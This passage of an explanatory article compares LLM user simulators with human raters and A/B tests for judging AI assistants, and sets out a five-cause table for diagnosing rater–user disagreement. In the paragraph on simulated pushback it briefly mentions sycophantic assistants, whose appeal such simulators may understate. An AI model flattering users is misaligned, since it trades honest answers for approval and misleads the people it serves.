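A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, less than 3% of what one with a person cost. Dou and colleagues conclude that simulators with profiles are a practical alternative to human evaluation. Their conclusion is reasonable for finding large differences, but the simulator was poor at ranking the nine writing assistants. Seven of them had average human ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, so there was little difference to detect. A developer choosing between two good versions also has to detect a small difference.

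Single conversations are hard to predict partly because people differ. When two workers wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point 42% of the time. The profiles may also have given the simulator an unfair advantage, because GPT-4o extracted each one from the worker's real conversation with that assistant. A profile that mentions frustration is a clue to how well the assistant did.

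A simulator can also rank products well without behaving much like a user. The simulated user in *AutoSim* (2026) ordered about 82% of pairs among 14 search systems the same way NIST's evaluation did. In a related comparison, an LLM judge that only assessed relevance, without simulating a user, agreed with NIST about as well. Realistic behavior matters more when the result depends on how the user reacts.

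### Where simulators fail

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The same assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators were more polite and gave more information up front. Only 1% of messages from the GPT-4o simulator were short, compared with 29% of people's. Testing with such easy customers can hide the difference between an assistant that asks for missing details and one that doesn't.

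Simulators can also react to different things than real users do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined public ChatGPT logs in which the assistant challenged or endorsed something the user had said. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, continuing the same conversations, pushed back 27.1% of the time after challenges and after endorsements alike. It responded mainly to whether the assistant was right, and sometimes corrected the claim it was supposed to be defending. A developer who relied on it could underestimate how much people dislike being contradicted and miss part of the appeal of a sycophantic assistant.

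After a challenge, Luna often repeated its request in different words. Huang estimates that counting these disguised objections as pushback would reduce the 12-point gap to between 5 and 8 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 were closer to real users in how much a challenge changed their behavior, but they pushed back far too often overall.

The choice of simulator can change an assistant's score. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the same assistant succeeded in 67.0% of retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. The researchers also compared a GPT-4o customer with people on 18 of the tasks. The average gap in success rates was 11.7 points for US speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who tests only with simulators may therefore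 misjudge the assistant more for some users than for others.

Two other studies used language models to predict the results of experiments directly. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) replayed 67 marketing tests with 1,000 simulated customers each. The simulation predicted the right direction 70% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing a positive effect. The simulated effects were much too large. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson (2026) found that a language model's raw answers underestimated the effect of Upworthy's headlines, recovering only 39% of the effect on people. Calibrating against human data greatly reduced the error in both studies. For the retail and airline tasks, Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for a broad comparison of assistants, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard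 tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Suppose raters prefer a new model, but users return less often when they have it. The developer can check five possible causes in turn.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Repeat both studies with new raters and users | One of the differences disappears |
| Task mix | Have raters compare the models on a random sample of live prompts | Raters now prefer the old model |
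| Waiting time | Slow the old model to the new one's speed for a third group | This group returns as rarely as the new model's users |
| Horizon | Extend the A/B test, and have raters judge again after learning the outcome | Users come to favor the new model, or raters the old one |
| Signal bias | Ask randomly chosen users whether the assistant solved their problem | They favor the new model although the live metric doesn't |

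In an invented example, raters prefer the new model in 56% of 1,000 comparisons (interval 53% to 59%). The developer then gives each model to 100,000 users for a week. Breadth is 0.300 with the old model and 0.296 with the new one, a relative drop of 1.3% (interval 0.5% to 2.2%).

Noise could explain the disagreement even though both intervals exclude a tie. If users didn't care which model they had, a significant loss would still appear in about one test in 40, so a team that runs many tests should repeat this one. Noise is much more likely to be the explanation when the intervals are wide. Hut and Masoero estimate that exact repeats of their marketing tests would agree on the direction of the effect only 69% of the time. But new votes don't remove errors that favor one model, so careful reviewers should also check a sample of replies from each.

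**Task mix.** The raters' prompts were 80% writing tasks, where the new model won 58% of comparisons, and 20% quick questions, where it won 48%. Live traffic is 30% writing and 70% quick questions. With that mix, the new model would win

0.3 × 58% + 0.7 × 48% = 51%

The mix of prompts explains most of the raters' preference but not why users return less often. The developer should sample prompts from before the A/B test, because the new model may have changed what its users ask.

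The developer also splits the A/B result by what each user mostly did before the test. Breadth rose by 0.3% among people who mostly used the assistant for writing and fell by 2.0% among people who mostly asked quick questions. Something about the new model seems to bother the second group.

The new model takes nine seconds to reply and the old one takes four, so a third group of 100,000 users gets the old model with a delay that brings it to nine seconds. This group's breadth is 0.297. The drop from the old model's 0.300 without the delay is statistically significant, while the remaining difference from the new model's 0.296 could be due to chance. Waiting therefore explains most of the loss, and perhaps all of it. If the third group's breadth had stayed at 0.300, waiting would not have been the cause. The developer could make the new model faster or use it only for writing.

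The developer would then track the lift over time. If it starts at −1.3% and rises above zero by the fourth week, users probably needed time to get used to the new model. The developer can distinguish this from seasonal changes by starting another group later. A few extra days may not reveal much. When Li and colleagues compared readouts after three and seven days, 88% of 286 contrasts had the same result (up, down or unclear), and none was significant in opposite directions.

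The developer can also collect hindsight ratings by showing raters what happened after each reply, such as whether the user's code ran or whether the user had to ask again. If the new model's win rate falls from 56% to 45% when raters see these outcomes, its replies looked better than they turned out to be.

**Signal bias.** A live metric can be wrong because of who gives feedback, what the feedback means or how the product records it. *From Metrics to Meaning*, by Zhao, Patterson and colleagues, describes an Amazon chatbot for which fewer than 5% of replies received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After an update, these ratings suggested that users were more satisfied, but a statistical model that predicted satisfaction from LLM-scored qualities of the replies suggested that they were less satisfied.

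Zhao and colleagues blame the small, self-selected group of people who clicked. They may be right, but they compared two months instead of randomly assigned groups, and the thumbs-based estimate uses only 134 ratings. They also trained their statistical model on the same kind of voluntary clicks, so it could have the same bias. Surveying randomly chosen users in both groups of an A/B test would be more convincing, if most of them answered.

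A breadth measure doesn't depend on clicks, but it can still mislead. The developer can give two groups the same model to check whether the product counts visits correctly, and can read a sample of return visits to see why people came back. If most of the lost visits were from people returning with an unsolved problem, the new model is working better and the raters were right.

If none of the five checks explains the disagreement, raters and users may want different things. The developer can test this by inviting a random sample of users to take the raters' test. If the users choose the old model, the two groups have different preferences. If they choose the new one, as the raters did, the disagreement probably comes from the difference between judging a reply and using the assistant.
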